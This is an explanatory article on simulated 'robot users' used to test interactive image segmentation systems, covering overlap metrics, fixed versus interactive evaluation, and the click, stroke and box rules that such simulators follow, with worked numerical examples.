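# Simulated "robot users" in the evaluation of interactive AI systems

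## What a robot user is

A robot user is a simulated user that picks each input by a fixed rule, usually with access to the right answer. A simulated user is any program that takes a person's place in testing an interactive system, which is software that produces its output over several rounds of user input. Examples of such software include photo editors that cut out an object after a few clicks, programs that radiologists use to outline tumours on scans, and chatbots. Testing these systems on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated users instead.

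The term "robot user" comes from research on interactive segmentation, the task of marking out an object in an image with the help of a user's clicks, strokes or boxes. In *Learning an Interactive Segmentation System*, Nickisch, Kohli and Rother (2009) used it for a program that places the next brush stroke on a photograph, and noted that the idea applies to any interactive system.

### The loop

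A user might want to separate a dog from the lawn around it in a photograph. The software stores the selection as a mask, a grid the size of the photograph with a 1 for every pixel of the dog and a 0 for every other pixel. *MMMS* (Schön, Kienle and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that most click-based tools follow.

The mask starts as all zeros. The user left-clicks the dog's flank to mark that point as part of the object. A neural network computes a new mask from the photograph, the click and the empty mask. Suppose the new mask covers the head and body but misses the tail and includes a patch of shadow under the belly. The user picks one of these two errors to fix, either left-clicking the tail to add it or right-clicking the shadow to remove it. The network then runs again on the photograph, both clicks and the previous mask. The rounds continue until the user finds the mask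 good enough.

In symbols, the mask after the next round is

m(t+1) = N(x, p(0…t), m(t))

where x is the image, p(0…t) is the list of all clicks so far, m(t) is the current mask and N is the network. The list of clicks over one whole task is the input trajectory. Two people who want the same dog will produce different trajectories. Each click responds to the mask before it, so a difference in the first click can alter everything after it.

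### Scoring the result

To score a mask, a tester needs something to compare it with. The reference mask is an outline that the tester takes as the right answer; many papers call it the "ground truth". Every pixel that matters then falls into one of three groups: pixels in both masks (true positives, TP), pixels in the predicted mask only (false positives, FP) and pixels in the reference mask only (false negatives, FN). Two scores for the overlap are in common use, and both run from 0 to 1:

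IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If the dog and the predicted mask each cover 10,000 pixels and share 8,000, then TP is 8,000, and FP and FN are 2,000 each. IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67, and Dice is 16,000 / 20,000, or 0.80. Medical researchers customarily report Dice and computer vision researchers IoU, according to the guidelines in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), so the same mask can have a much higher reported score in a medical paper.

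On a single image, IoU and Dice rank systems the same way, because a higher IoU always means a higher Dice: Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that the rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several images. For example, if system A has IoU scores of 1.00 and 0.30 on two photographs and system B has 0.64 on both, A leads on mean IoU, 0.65 to 0.64, but B leads on mean Dice, 0.78 to 0.73.

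Neither score measures how much work the user did. For that, researchers use the number of clicks (NoC) a system needs to reach a set overlap, such as 90% IoU for NoC@90. Some objects never reach the target, so testers usually stop at 20 clicks, count the attempt as a failure and enter it in the average as 20. An object that would have needed 21 clicks therefore counts the same as one that would never have reached the target, and some papers report failures separately for this reason. The system of Schön and colleagues had an average NoC@90 of 1.54 on GrabCut, a small and easy set of photographs, and 6.10 on SBD, a harder set. The other common design fixes the number of clicks and reports the overlap after, say, one, three and five.

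All of this assumes that every click takes the same effort. Kohli, Nickisch and colleagues (2012), in *User-centric Learning and Evaluation of Interactive Segmentation Systems*, timed people using a brush and found that marks near the edge of the object took longer per pixel, since the user has to avoid crossing the edge. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of the mathematics of human corrections, likewise warns against assuming that fewer marks mean less human effort. Some testers try to convert clicks into time. *SAM 2* (2024), which presents a model for cutting objects out of video, includes a formula for annotation time in its tests that adds up the time spent looking through the video, finding the object in a frame and making each click. The result is still an estimate, because the session is simulated and no person is timed.

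### Why a person in the loop makes testing harder

An automatic segmentation program is easy to test. The tester runs it on a thousand photographs, compares each output with a reference mask and reports the average score. Anyone with the same files can repeat the test or use it to evaluate another program.

The inputs to an interactive system can't all be listed in advance, because the second click depends on the first mask, and two systems will return different first masks. If one misses the dog's tail and the other misses an ear, a sensible user would click in a different place for each.

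Users are a further complication. Kohli and colleagues note that they behave differently from one another, prefer different kinds of input, tolerate different amounts of error, and may learn as they go. They want a satisfying result quickly and without trouble, a goal that is easy to understand but hard to write as a formula.

People also stop when they are satisfied, which can be well before the result is perfect. The 12 participants in the study by Kohli and colleagues could press a "Next" button whenever they liked, and pressed it most often when between 1% and 1.5% of the pixels were still wrong. Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, asked nine residents (doctors in specialist training) to outline structures on scans and move on once a result looked satisfactory. The masks they accepted had a Dice of about 0.885, which corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.79. A test in which the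 robot user keeps clicking until the mask reaches 90% IoU therefore includes clicks that these doctors would mostly not have made.

### Four ways to run the test

Kohli and colleagues compare four methods. The table below follows their ratings, with a column added for where the inputs come from.

| Method | Source of the inputs | Do inputs respond to the output? | Time | Price | Tuning a system's settings |
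|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | People or a program, once, in advance | No | Fast | Very low | The usual practice before their paper |
| User study | Recruited participants | Yes | Slow | Very high | Infeasible |
| Crowdsourcing | Online workers | Yes | Slow | Moderate | Conceivable |
| Robot user | A rule | Yes | Fast | Low | Feasible |

With fixed inputs, the tester records or computes a set of clicks or strokes once and gives it to every system. This method takes the least work and is the easiest to repeat, but it removes the feedback loop, because the inputs don't change in response to the system's errors.

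A user study is the most realistic of the four and can reveal things that nobody would have guessed from the software alone. Sporring describes an early example, a 2003 test of a tool named Crayons, in which ten people trained a program to pick out skin in images by painting examples and correcting its mistakes. They finished in three to four minutes with one learning algorithm but took more than ten with another, whose updates after each correction were faster but worse. However, participants need time to get used to each system (Kohli and colleagues compare them to an ordinary driver put in a Formula 1 car), and a study needs many participants for its averages to be reliable.

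A user study is also too slow for a developer who wants to try many versions. To tune one setting, Kohli and colleagues tested 30 values on 50 photographs, which required 1,500 cut-outs. Their user study, with 12 people, ten photographs and three systems, produced 360 cut-outs.

Crowdsourcing means paying strangers on a site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do the cutting out. It costs less and still uses real people, but the tester has to guard against workers who cheat. In their table, Kohli and colleagues rate it "conceivable" for tuning, but in their text they rule it out when there are thousands of candidate systems.

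The paper that proposed the robot user also gave it the best combination of marks. The original table has a column for whether the user can learn, and the robot user gets a "yes" there, as do the two methods that involve people. That mark is generous, because although a programmer can write a rule that imitates a practised user, the rule that Kohli and colleagues went on to use does not change with practice. The original table also has no column for realism, the property most in doubt for a robot user.

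### The definition

Formally, a robot user is a function. Kohli and colleagues write it as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps a situation to an action:

next input = s(image, reference mask, past inputs, current output)

The most common choice of s is the centre rule, which places each click in the middle of the largest wrongly labelled region. In the dog example, the program subtracts the predicted mask from the reference mask and finds two errors: a missing tail of 900 pixels and a wrongly included shadow of 400 pixels. It places a positive click in the middle of the tail, since that region is larger. The network then computes a new mask, and the program repeats the process.

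One of the robot user's four arguments is the system's current output, which lets it respond to what the system has just produced. *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images* (Marinov, Jäger and colleagues, 2023), a review of 121 methods, uses "robot user" more broadly, to cover both iterative and non-iterative ones. An iterative robot user generates each input from the errors in the last prediction. A non-iterative one produces all its inputs at once, without using the current output, and the system makes a single prediction from them. This makes it close to a fixed set of inputs written by a program.

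The other is the reference mask. *RBA* (2026), on tracing blood vessels in eye scans, derives its clicks from the reference mask and notes that a real user does not have one. A person judges by eye, from an idea of the object, and may overlook an error that subtracting one mask from the other finds at once. Some recent programs also do without the reference mask. *TriSegAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a multimodal language model look at views of a 3D scan, judge where the current mask is wrong and choose the next click. The best version of the agent reached a mean Dice of 0.70 on 690 targets. The same segmentation model reached 0.79 when given five clicks computed from the reference mask. Part of the gap arises because the agent also has to find the target from a written description, but the gap gives some sense of how much the reference mask can help.

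The function has no rule for stopping. It returns a next input each time the tester calls it, and the tester decides when to stop, using a cap on clicks or a threshold on overlap. The function also doesn't model time, so a robot user never hesitates or gets tired unless somebody programs it to.

### Where robot users are at work

Robot users are now routine in tests of interactive segmentation. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a successor to the SAM 2 video model, reports interactive results with three clicks on each corrected frame, the same set-up that SAM 2 used with simulated clicks. *NegROI* (2026) applies much the same rule to 3D scenes and describes it as approximating an "oracle user" who always clicks the most informative mistake. *SelectAnyTree* (2026), on laser scans of forests, says it simulates users because recording real sessions at scale is impractical. It acknowledges that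 its first click is a best case, not a model of where a person would click. Developers also use robot users to train systems, because training needs far more clicks than any group of annotators could supply.

Outside segmentation, simulated users stand in for people who search, rate products or hold a conversation. Balog and Zhai (2025) argue in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. That is surely right, but it leaves open how imperfect a simulator can be before its results mislead.

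*SAMI3D-DW* (Gong, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on 13,826 objects in 4,326 CT and MR scans. Every system received the same first click on each object, and a robot user then chose up to four more based on that system's errors. The same comparison with human users would have taken more than 400,000 clicks. After five clicks, the paper's own system had a mean Dice score of 0.777, and the next best scored 0.750. Gong, Su and colleagues state that their protocol does not reproduce the imprecision, stopping decisions, timing or variability of real users.

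Whether the same system would have won with radiologists at the mouse depends on whether the robot user's inputs match those of real people, and whether any mismatch changes the ranking of the systems under test. If the robot user clicks more precisely than any person, it could raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But if one of two closely matched systems handles off-centre clicks less well than the other, even a small mismatch might be enough to reverse a lead of 0.03.

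## Testing on a fixed set of inputs

The simplest way to compare interactive systems is to treat them as if they were automatic, by giving them all the same fixed inputs and scoring the resulting masks. Kohli and colleagues call this static evaluation. The score of a system N is

S(N) = average over images k of overlap( N(x_k, p_k), reference mask_k )

where x_k is the image and p_k is its fixed set of strokes, clicks or boxes.

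Researchers at the time mostly chose the strokes themselves. Kohli and colleagues made two fixed sets. For one, they drew about four rough brush strokes per image, looking at the reference mask and ignoring the photograph. For the other, a program made two copies of the reference mask, one shrunk by 7 pixels and one expanded by 7 pixels. It marked everything inside the smaller shape as object and everything outside the larger one as background, leaving the system to label only the narrow band in between. The photographs were at most 241 by 161 pixels, and the strokes left far more of each one to label than the band did.

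### The argument against fixed inputs

A tester usually wants to know which system will work best for people. A score on fixed inputs answers that question only if three things are true:

1. The fixed inputs resemble those that people would give.
2. The same inputs suit every system about equally well.
3. The mask from the fixed inputs is a good guide to the masks that follow once a user starts correcting.

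Kohli and colleagues dispute all three.

One objection to fixed inputs is that they might be very different from the ones actual users make. The tight band is a clear example, because nobody could draw it without already having the outline. But this objection applies to the choice of inputs, not to fixing them in advance. A tester could address it by recording strokes from real people, and it would apply equally to a robot user that made unrealistic strokes.

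The objection that systems need different inputs is harder to answer. Kohli and colleagues compare two families of program. A geodesic program assigns each unmarked pixel to the stroke with the shortest path to it, counting a path as longer if it crosses a change in colour. If the object stroke is close to the object's edge and the background stroke is far away, the outline tends to shift towards the background, so these programs do best when both strokes are equally far from the edge. A graph-cut program finds the outline with the lowest total penalty anywhere between the strokes, so their exact distance matters less. Giving both programs the same strokes, at unequal distances from the edge, therefore puts the geodesic program at a disadvantage.

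The performance of newer systems also depends on the kind of input. In *From Static to Interactive* (2026), the IoU of SAM 2 on one set of photographs ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 across the three kinds of input it accepted. It did better than a rival model with boxes and with clicks, but worse when the input mixed positive and negative clicks. In *RadioActive*, a benchmark for 3D medical scans, Ulrich, Wald and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models did worse than medical ones when given points on each slice of a scan, but better when given boxes. A box is less ambiguous than a point, and the researchers suggest that medical training helps a model guess what an ambiguous point refers to.

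Even the number of inputs can change which model performs best. *Prompting with the human-touch* (Magg, ter Wee et al., 2026) compared models on CT scans of bones and implants. Med-SAM2 was the best 3D model when the input was a box on a single slice, but nnInteractive outperformed it when the models received inputs on several slices.

The remaining objection is that a static score doesn't show how fast a result improves. One system might need a single stroke and another many, but they get the same score if the full set of strokes gives both the same mask. A tester could partly fix this by supplying the strokes one at a time and plotting the score after each. That would measure how a system responds to more input, but not how it responds to correction, because the strokes would still not be aimed at its errors.

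Rankings can change as corrections accumulate. *SAM 3* reports that, across 37 datasets, the older SAM 2.1 was slightly ahead after one click, with a mean IoU of 0.664 against 0.661. SAM 3 led by 0.813 to 0.803 after three clicks and by 0.851 to 0.843 after five. The gaps are small, but a test with only one click per object would have ranked SAM 2.1 first.

Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*. They ran four systems through 100 rounds of simulated corrections on medical scans. Two process a scan slice by slice (2D) and two process it as a volume (3D). On the prostate, the 3D systems led at the start, but after about 30 rounds both 2D systems had passed the better 3D system. On the core of brain tumours, a 2D system took the lead after about 60 rounds, and on the pancreas the better 3D system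 stayed ahead throughout. Thirty rounds is a lot, though, with up to two clicks in each, and a clinician who gives up after five rounds might well be better served by the system that led at the start.

Corrections can also shrink a lead without reversing it. On LVOSv2, a set of long videos, SAM 3 scored 88.5 points and SAM 2.1 scored 79.6 when each model received one mask and had to track the object from there. When a robot user could go back and correct frames, SAM 3 scored 89.7 and SAM 2 scored 87.9. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have used the same release of the older model. Still, it makes sense that corrections would help most where a tracker tends to lose the object.

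### An example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a tester looks at a single row of 100 pixels from a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The dog covers positions 0 to 60 and the lawn covers the rest. The dog's shadow on the lawn ends at 70, and the shadow's edge is sharper than the dog's. System A draws the outline halfway between the nearest dog stroke and the nearest lawn stroke. System B draws it at the sharpest edge between those two strokes.

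| Inputs | IoU of system A | IoU of system B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stroke at 40, lawn stroke at 84 | 0.97 | 0.86 | A |
| Dog stroke at 16, lawn stroke at 84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | B |
| Dog stroke at 40, lawn stroke at 84, then one correction | 0.84 | 1.00 | B |

With strokes at 40 and 84, A draws the outline at 62, which gives an IoU of 60/62. B draws it at the end of the shadow, which gives an IoU of 60/70.

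Now the tester moves the dog stroke from 40 to 16. The new position is still on the dog, so the stroke is just as correct. But A's outline moves to 50, which cuts off part of the dog, while B's stays where it was, so B is now narrowly ahead.

In the last row, the strokes are back at 40 and 84, and a robot user makes one correction in the middle of each system's error. B's error runs from 60 to 70, so the robot user marks 65 as lawn. B then draws its outline at the sharpest edge between 40 and 65, which is the edge of the dog, and its mask becomes perfect. A's error runs from 60 to 62, so the robot user marks 61 as lawn. A then draws its outline halfway between 40 and 61, and its mask gets worse.

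Real systems are less crude than these two, but corrections sometimes make their results worse too. Esmaeili and colleagues found that SegVol, the stronger of their 3D systems, improved with the first clicks but got worse as more were added, especially on small scans. They suspect that densely packed points make SegVol mark too little of the target.

### Tuning on fixed inputs and tuning with a robot user

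Kohli and colleagues also tested whether the choice of inputs matters when a developer tunes a system. They used 50 photographs and two graph-cut systems: GrabCut, and GrabCutAdvanced, which also deletes small stray patches from the mask. Both systems choose the mask y with the lowest total cost:

E(y) = Σ_p E_p(y_p) + Σ_(p,q) |y_p − y_q| / dist(p,q) · ( w_i + w_c · exp(−β ‖x_p − x_q‖²) )

The first sum, over pixels, is low when each pixel's colour x_p fits the colours the system has learned for its label, object or background. The second sum, over pairs of neighbouring pixels, adds a penalty wherever the outline separates a pair. The setting w_i is a constant penalty, which keeps the outline short. The setting w_c is an extra penalty that shrinks as the two colours become more different, which pushes the outline towards visible edges. The setting w_β scales β and so controls how quickly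 the extra penalty shrinks.

They tuned the three settings one at a time, first on the hand-made strokes, then on the tight band, and then with a robot user that started from the hand-made strokes and added up to 20 more. They scored each session by converting e, the percentage of wrong pixels after each stroke, into a penalty and averaging the penalties. The penalty is zero up to an e of 1.5 and 5 − 5/(e − 0.5)² above that, so it is 3.75 when 2.5% of pixels are wrong and always stays below 5.

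| System | Inputs for tuning | w_c | w_i | w_β | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrabCutAdvanced | Hand-made strokes | 0.22 ± 0.52 | 0.47 ± 8.19 | 3.31 ± 2.13 | 1.19 |
| GrabCutAdvanced | Tight band | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 4.39 ± 4.40 | 9.73 ± 7.92 | 1.04 |
| GrabCutAdvanced | Robot user | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 4.31 ± 0.17 | 2.21 ± 3.62 | 1.00 |
| GrabCut | Hand-made strokes | 0.57 ± 0.90 | 5.00 ± 0.17 | 1.10 ± 0.96 | 1.46 |
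| GrabCut | Tight band | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 4.39 ± 4.40 | 4.85 ± 6.29 | 1.52 |
| GrabCut | Robot user | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 4.72 ± 1.16 | 1.70 ± 1.11 | 1.38 |

Tuning with the robot user gave the lowest test error for both systems. Kohli and colleagues conclude that a developer has to train an interactive system interactively.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because of how they measured the test error. In an earlier report of the experiment, Nickisch and colleagues describe the systems as interactive at test time and plot the error stroke by stroke, so the robot user evidently supplied the test inputs as well. This favours the settings tuned with the robot user, because only they had been tuned for the kind of input in the test. If the test had used hand-made strokes, the settings tuned on hand-made strokes would have had the same advantage. A neutral test would have had people use all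 three versions. Kohli and colleagues did run a study with 12 people, but it tested each system with only one group of settings.

The margins are also small. For GrabCutAdvanced, the robot user scores 1.00 against 1.04 for the tight band. The earlier report ranks them differently for the same system. Averaged over the session, the tight band did best at 0.82, followed by the hand-made strokes at 0.98 and the robot user at 1.01. The robot user led only on the error at the end of the session, with 0.32 against 0.38 for the strokes and 0.42 for the band. The uncertainties on all these figures are between 0.13 and 0.18, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which of the three is best.

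The results give some reason to distrust any single fixed set. The tight band was a better guide than the hand-made strokes for GrabCutAdvanced and a worse one for GrabCut, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. Averaging the two values would not have been safe either, because for GrabCutAdvanced the robot user led to a w_c of 0.03, lower than the value from either fixed set. However, many of the uncertainties in the table are as large as the values themselves, so quite different settings would have worked about as well.

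### Why recorded inputs only work for the first round

For the first input, recording real people combines the realism of a user study with the low cost of a fixed set. Before the first click, the system hasn't produced a mask, so the person responds only to the image and the object they want. The click can't depend on the system, so a tester can give it to any system, including one that didn't exist when the person clicked.

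Every later click is a response to a particular mask. In the invented example, a person using system B would mark position 65 as lawn, because B had wrongly included it in the dog. Replaying that click would give system A no new information, since A had already labelled 65 as lawn. The recording would contain no click responding to A's error, between 60 and 62, or to an error that only a new system makes.

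Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *RClicks*, for which they collected 475,544 clicks from people on the internet. They note that real clicks over several rounds would have to be collected again for every method and every round. About 185,000 of their clicks are first clicks, which they use directly to compare systems. The other 290,000 required masks with errors for people to correct, so they ran three existing systems on the first clicks and, for each image, picked the best mask with an IoU of no more than 0.95. People then clicked on the errors in that mask. These clicks show how people correct errors in general, but they can't serve as the second round for another system that makes different errors. They instead used their data to train a model that predicts where people would click on any given error.

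Recorded conversations have the same fault. Nickisch and colleagues say that their reasoning applies to any interactive system, which would include chatbots. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to book a table, the chatbot asks how many people are coming, and the person answers "four". A tester then replays the person's messages to a second chatbot, which asks what time they would like to eat and gets the same answer, "four". If the second chatbot books a table for four o'clock, it will lose points for a mistake that the recording caused. The opening request is safe to reuse, like a first click.

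A tester can avoid the mismatch by supplying the whole recorded conversation, including the first chatbot's replies, and scoring only the second chatbot's next reply. But then the second chatbot is continuing a conversation it might never have had. If it tends to ask confusing questions early on, this test won't reveal that problem.

### Why testers still use fixed inputs

Once people have recorded a fixed set of inputs, testing another model takes no more of their time. Magg and colleagues asked 20 medical students to place boxes and centre points on CT slices, which took them a median of almost nine hours each. Reusing these inputs was valid because each model received its inputs once and nobody corrected the result. The team first compared 11 models on boxes and points computed from the reference masks, then ran the students' inputs only on the best ones, which reduced the number of runs.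 Scores were lower with the students' inputs than with the computed ones.

A test with fixed inputs is also easier to repeat, because nobody has to reproduce the details of somebody else's robot user. It is fair in the sense that every system gets the same information. In an interactive test, two systems that make different errors receive different clicks, and one may get more helpful clicks than the other.

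It can be hard, though, to say what counts as "the same information". Some models accept only boxes, and SAM-Med3D accepts only one point at a time. Esmaeili and colleagues recommend using only inputs that every system in the comparison supports, so they limited their own test to single points. *PGE-SAM* (2026), on segmenting degraded images, instead simulates five rounds of input for every model but adds a separate box-only result for two medical models that do much better with boxes. On medical scans, a 2D model needs an input on every slice, while a 3D model often needs only a few for the whole volume. Ulrich and colleagues point out that a test with one box per slice therefore gives 2D models much more help and assumes more work than any clinician would do.

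Ulrich and colleagues also complain that many medical studies still test only a single round of input. Recent work supports this. Magg and colleagues compared 11 models without any corrections. The earlier comparisons they review all used inputs computed from a reference mask, though at least one included corrections. *From Static to Interactive* reports a single score for each kind of input. *SAM 3* has interactive tests, but its main test of video tracking gives every model the same starting mask. That is reasonable for tracking, where the user may want to mark an object once and let the software do the rest.

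Language model tests have a close equivalent in the fixed template, which is the wording placed around each question. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as one that uses the same template for every question and every model. This suits a tester who thinks a good model should cope with any reasonable wording, but it is less useful to a company choosing a model for a product. The company would adjust the wording to whichever model it picked, and the model that does best on the shared template may not do best after that adjustment.

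## The rules by which robot users choose their inputs

Under the centre rule, a robot user clicks in the middle of the largest wrongly labelled region. A program needs exact definitions of "largest" and "middle", and two common definitions can put the click in different places.

### The centre rule as an algorithm

The version that Kohli and colleagues used works like this:

1. Compare the current mask with the reference mask and keep every pixel where they differ.
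2. Group these pixels into connected regions, so that pixels that touch belong together.
3. Count the pixels in each region and keep the region with the most.
4. For each pixel in that region, measure the distance to the nearest pixel outside it. Choose the pixel with the greatest distance.
5. Mark that pixel as object if the reference mask has a 1 there, and as background if it has a 0.

Step 4 keeps the click away from edges, which people find harder to mark. Step 1 counts a missing patch and a wrongly included patch as one region if they touch.

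Some robot users paint a dot instead of clicking. Kohli and colleagues' robot user paints one with a radius of 4 pixels and shrinks it near the object's edge to avoid crossing that edge. *Seeded Laplaican* (2017) applies the same rule to a system that works from brush strokes, using a dot 17 pixels across. Its robot user starts from one object stroke and three background strokes placed by hand and adds up to 20 more.

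In a click-based tool the mask starts empty, so the whole object counts as an error and the robot user first clicks in the middle of it. *Rethinking Annotator Simulation* (Marinov, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of tumour scans, treats the first click as a separate case and places it at the centre of the largest part if the object has several. Its robot users place two clicks per round, one for missing tumour and one for wrongly included tissue, so ten rounds means 20 clicks.

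Some programs define the middle as the average position of the region's pixels. If the region is shaped like a crescent, that point can lie outside it, and the click would then mark a pixel that was already correct. When this happens, one method in the review of medical systems by Marinov and colleagues thins the region down to a skeleton, a line along its middle, and moves the click to the nearest point on that line. The five steps above don't need this repair because they choose the pixel furthest from the edge, which is always inside the region.

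### When "largest" means widest

Suppose a mask misses two separate parts of an object: a 5 × 5 pixel block and a strip 1 pixel high and 30 pixels long. The strip is larger, with 30 pixels to the block's 25, so the centre rule selects the strip.

The distances from step 4 look quite different. In the block they are:

```
1 1 1 1 1
1 2 2 2 1
1 2 3 2 1
1 2 2 2 1
1 1 1 1 1
```

Every pixel in the strip is at a distance of 1 from a correctly labelled pixel directly above or below it, so all 30 tie for the "middle". A program that breaks ties by taking the first pixel it finds would click on one end of the strip.

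A common variant leaves out the counting. It measures the distance for every wrong pixel in the image and clicks where the distance is greatest, which here is the centre of the block, with a distance of 3 against 1. Schön, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) describe this variant in detail in *SkipClick*, which presents a system for cutting out winter sports equipment. Their program computes the distances separately for missing pixels and wrongly included ones, clicks at the higher of the two maxima and labels the click to match. They call this common practice and take it from Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin (2021), in *Reviving Iterative Training with Mask Guidance for Interactive Segmentation*.

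The choice of rule can change a system's score. Suppose the object has 280 pixels, the mask has no other errors, and one click repairs the whole region it lands in. The IoU starts at 225/280, or 0.80. Repairing the strip raises it to 0.91, and repairing the block raises it to 0.89. The same system, starting from the same mask, therefore needs one click to reach 90% IoU under the largest-area rule and two under the greatest-distance rule.

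Neither rule clearly imitates a person better. Long thin errors often run along an object's outline, where the mask is off by a pixel or so, and a user might well ignore them and fix a visible hole first. The greatest-distance rule also leaves these errors until last. But it would put off correcting a missing cable or ski pole too, which a user would notice immediately.

The wording of a rule can easily differ from what its designers intended, as an older example shows. In *Deep Interactive Object Selection*, an early neural network for this task, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) wanted to imitate a user who clicks in the middle of the region of greatest error. Their rule picks the mislabelled pixel furthest from the boundary of the current selection and from the borders of the image. Taken literally, this rule does not pick the middle. If the selection covers a dog's body but not its tail,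 the rule picks the tip of the tail, because the nearest boundary of the selection is at the tail's base.

### Choosing at random

The centre rule always gives the same click for the same mask, so, unlike random rules, it can't show how a system copes with ordinary variation between users. The simplest random rule picks any pixel in the image and looks up its label in the reference mask. A more useful one picks only from the pixels the system labelled wrongly, with equal probability. The review by Marinov and colleagues puts every medical adaptation of the Segment Anything Model, the predecessor of SAM 2, in this group.

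Uniform sampling often hits the edge of an error, because that is where many of the pixels are. Weighted sampling makes the middle more likely by giving each wrong pixel a probability in proportion to its distance from the edge:

P(x) = D(x) / Σ D(y)

where D is the distance and the sum runs over all wrong pixels y. Some medical systems use a steeper version that replaces each D with e^D. The table applies these rules to the block and the strip.

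| Rule | Chance of clicking the block | Chance of clicking the strip | Chance of clicking the block's centre pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest area | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Greatest distance | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform | 45% | 55% | 1.8% |
| Weighted by distance | 54% | 46% | 4.6% |
| Weighted by e^distance | 60% | 40% | 9.8% |

Even with the steepest weighting, about nine in ten clicks miss the centre pixel. Weighted sampling therefore ties clicks to the centre much less closely than its description suggests, at least for small errors.

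Other rules fall in between. When simulating clicks for training, Sofiiuk and colleagues remove pixels from the edge of the error until a quarter of its area is left, then pick a random point from what remains. They did this because networks trained on exact centre clicks behaved unstably when a user clicked near an edge. Wang and colleagues pick random points in the errors but skip any region below a size threshold, which crudely models which errors a user would ignore. Amrehn, Strumia and colleagues, in *Interactive Neural Network Robot User Investigation for Medical Image Segmentation*, tried this rule with thresholds from 10 to 40 pixels. With a threshold of 20, both the block and the strip would qualify. With 40, neither would, and the robot user would have nothing left to correct.

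### Placing several seeds at once

Xu and colleagues wrote a second rule to generate training examples for their network. It uses the reference mask to place a whole set of clicks, or "seeds", without using any output.

For the object, the program draws between one and five random pixels. They have to be a minimum distance from each other and from the object's edge. For the background, it uses one of three methods, each with equal probability:

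- It scatters up to ten seeds in a band that extends 40 pixels out from the object.
- It places up to five seeds on each of the other objects in the photograph.
- It spreads ten seeds around the object. The first is random, and each later one goes to the point in the band that is furthest from the earlier seeds and from the band's own edges.

Xu and colleagues made 15 sets of seeds per object, about 80,000 in total. They say that the first two methods are harder for a network to learn because they don't always resemble what users typically do, and that the evenly spaced ring is easy to learn but has a strong pattern. Using all three worked better than using any one of them. This supports mixing rules in training, but it doesn't show that any of the rules resembles how people choose inputs.

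*Iteratively Trained Interactive Segmentation* (2018) used this sampling for the initial clicks. Amrehn and colleagues used a simplified version with one, five or ten seeds of each kind and a band of 20 pixels instead of 40. Results "with Xu's robot user" can therefore be based on rather different inputs, including those generated by the separate rule that Xu and colleagues used for testing.

### Drawing lines

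At about the same time as Kohli and colleagues, McGuinness and O'Connor, in *Toward Automated Evaluation of Interactive Segmentation*, developed robot users for systems that take brush strokes. They had already run an experiment in which 20 people cut out objects, so they could compare the two. They tried four rules:

1. Paint a dot at the wrong pixel furthest from any correct one. The radius is half the distance to the edge, up to 20 pixels, because people use bigger brushes on bigger errors.
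2. Paint the same kind of dot at a random wrong pixel, weighted by distance.
3. Choose two such random pixels in the same region and join them by the shortest path that stays inside it.
4. Join them by a path that keeps towards the middle of the region.

The third rule exists because a straight line between two points can leave a curved region. The program treats each wrong pixel as a node, links it to its eight neighbours and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The result tends to hug the inside of every bend, which looks unnatural. The fourth rule corrects this by making steps near the middle cheaper:

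cost of a step to y = length of the step × exp( −D(y) / D_max )

where D_max is the greatest distance in the region. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, but then central steps would cost more and the path would avoid the middle, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The experiment tested all four rules on 100 objects with four systems, for up to 100 steps each. Two of the systems were close competitors: seeded region growing, which expands outwards from the user's marks, and SIOX (Simple Interactive Object Extraction). The table gives the mean IoU of these two systems at the end.

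| Rule | Seeded region growing | SIOX |
|---|---|---|
| Dot at the furthest pixel | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Dot at a weighted random pixel | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Shortest line | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Line through the middle | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Region growing scores higher than SIOX under three of the four rules and much lower under the other. The first two rules differ mainly in how close the dots are to the centre of the error, and moving them off centre lowered region growing's score by 0.16 and SIOX's by only 0.06. So the choice of rule can determine which system scores higher. The weighted random dots were misleading in this case, since the experiment with people didn't support the idea that SIOX was consistently better. McGuinness and O'Connor recommend the fourth rule, whose results were among the closest to those of their participants.

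Later medical systems mostly simulate strokes by skeletonising the error region, which gives a line along its middle in one step. Sofiiuk and colleagues say that so few neural networks use strokes partly because realistic ones are hard to simulate.

### Boxes and deliberate noise

For systems that accept a box, the robot user usually supplies a tight box. The program finds the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest pixels of the reference mask and draws a rectangle through them. Some systems take those four extreme points as clicks instead.

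A person who drags a box around an object with a mouse rarely places all four sides exactly, so some testers add jitter, moving each side by a small random amount. For an object 100 pixels wide and 50 high, moving every side out by just 5 pixels makes the box 32% larger, and moving every side in by 5 cuts off part of the object. Two of the studies that Marinov and colleagues review tested the Segment Anything Model with and without jitter, and both found that it did best with the exact box.

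Robot users can also add jitter to their clicks. *Localized Interactive Instance Segmentation* (2020) starts from the average position of the object's pixels and moves the click 20 to 50 pixels in a random direction, as long as it stays on the object. This varies the training clicks and allows for users who don't click the exact centre.

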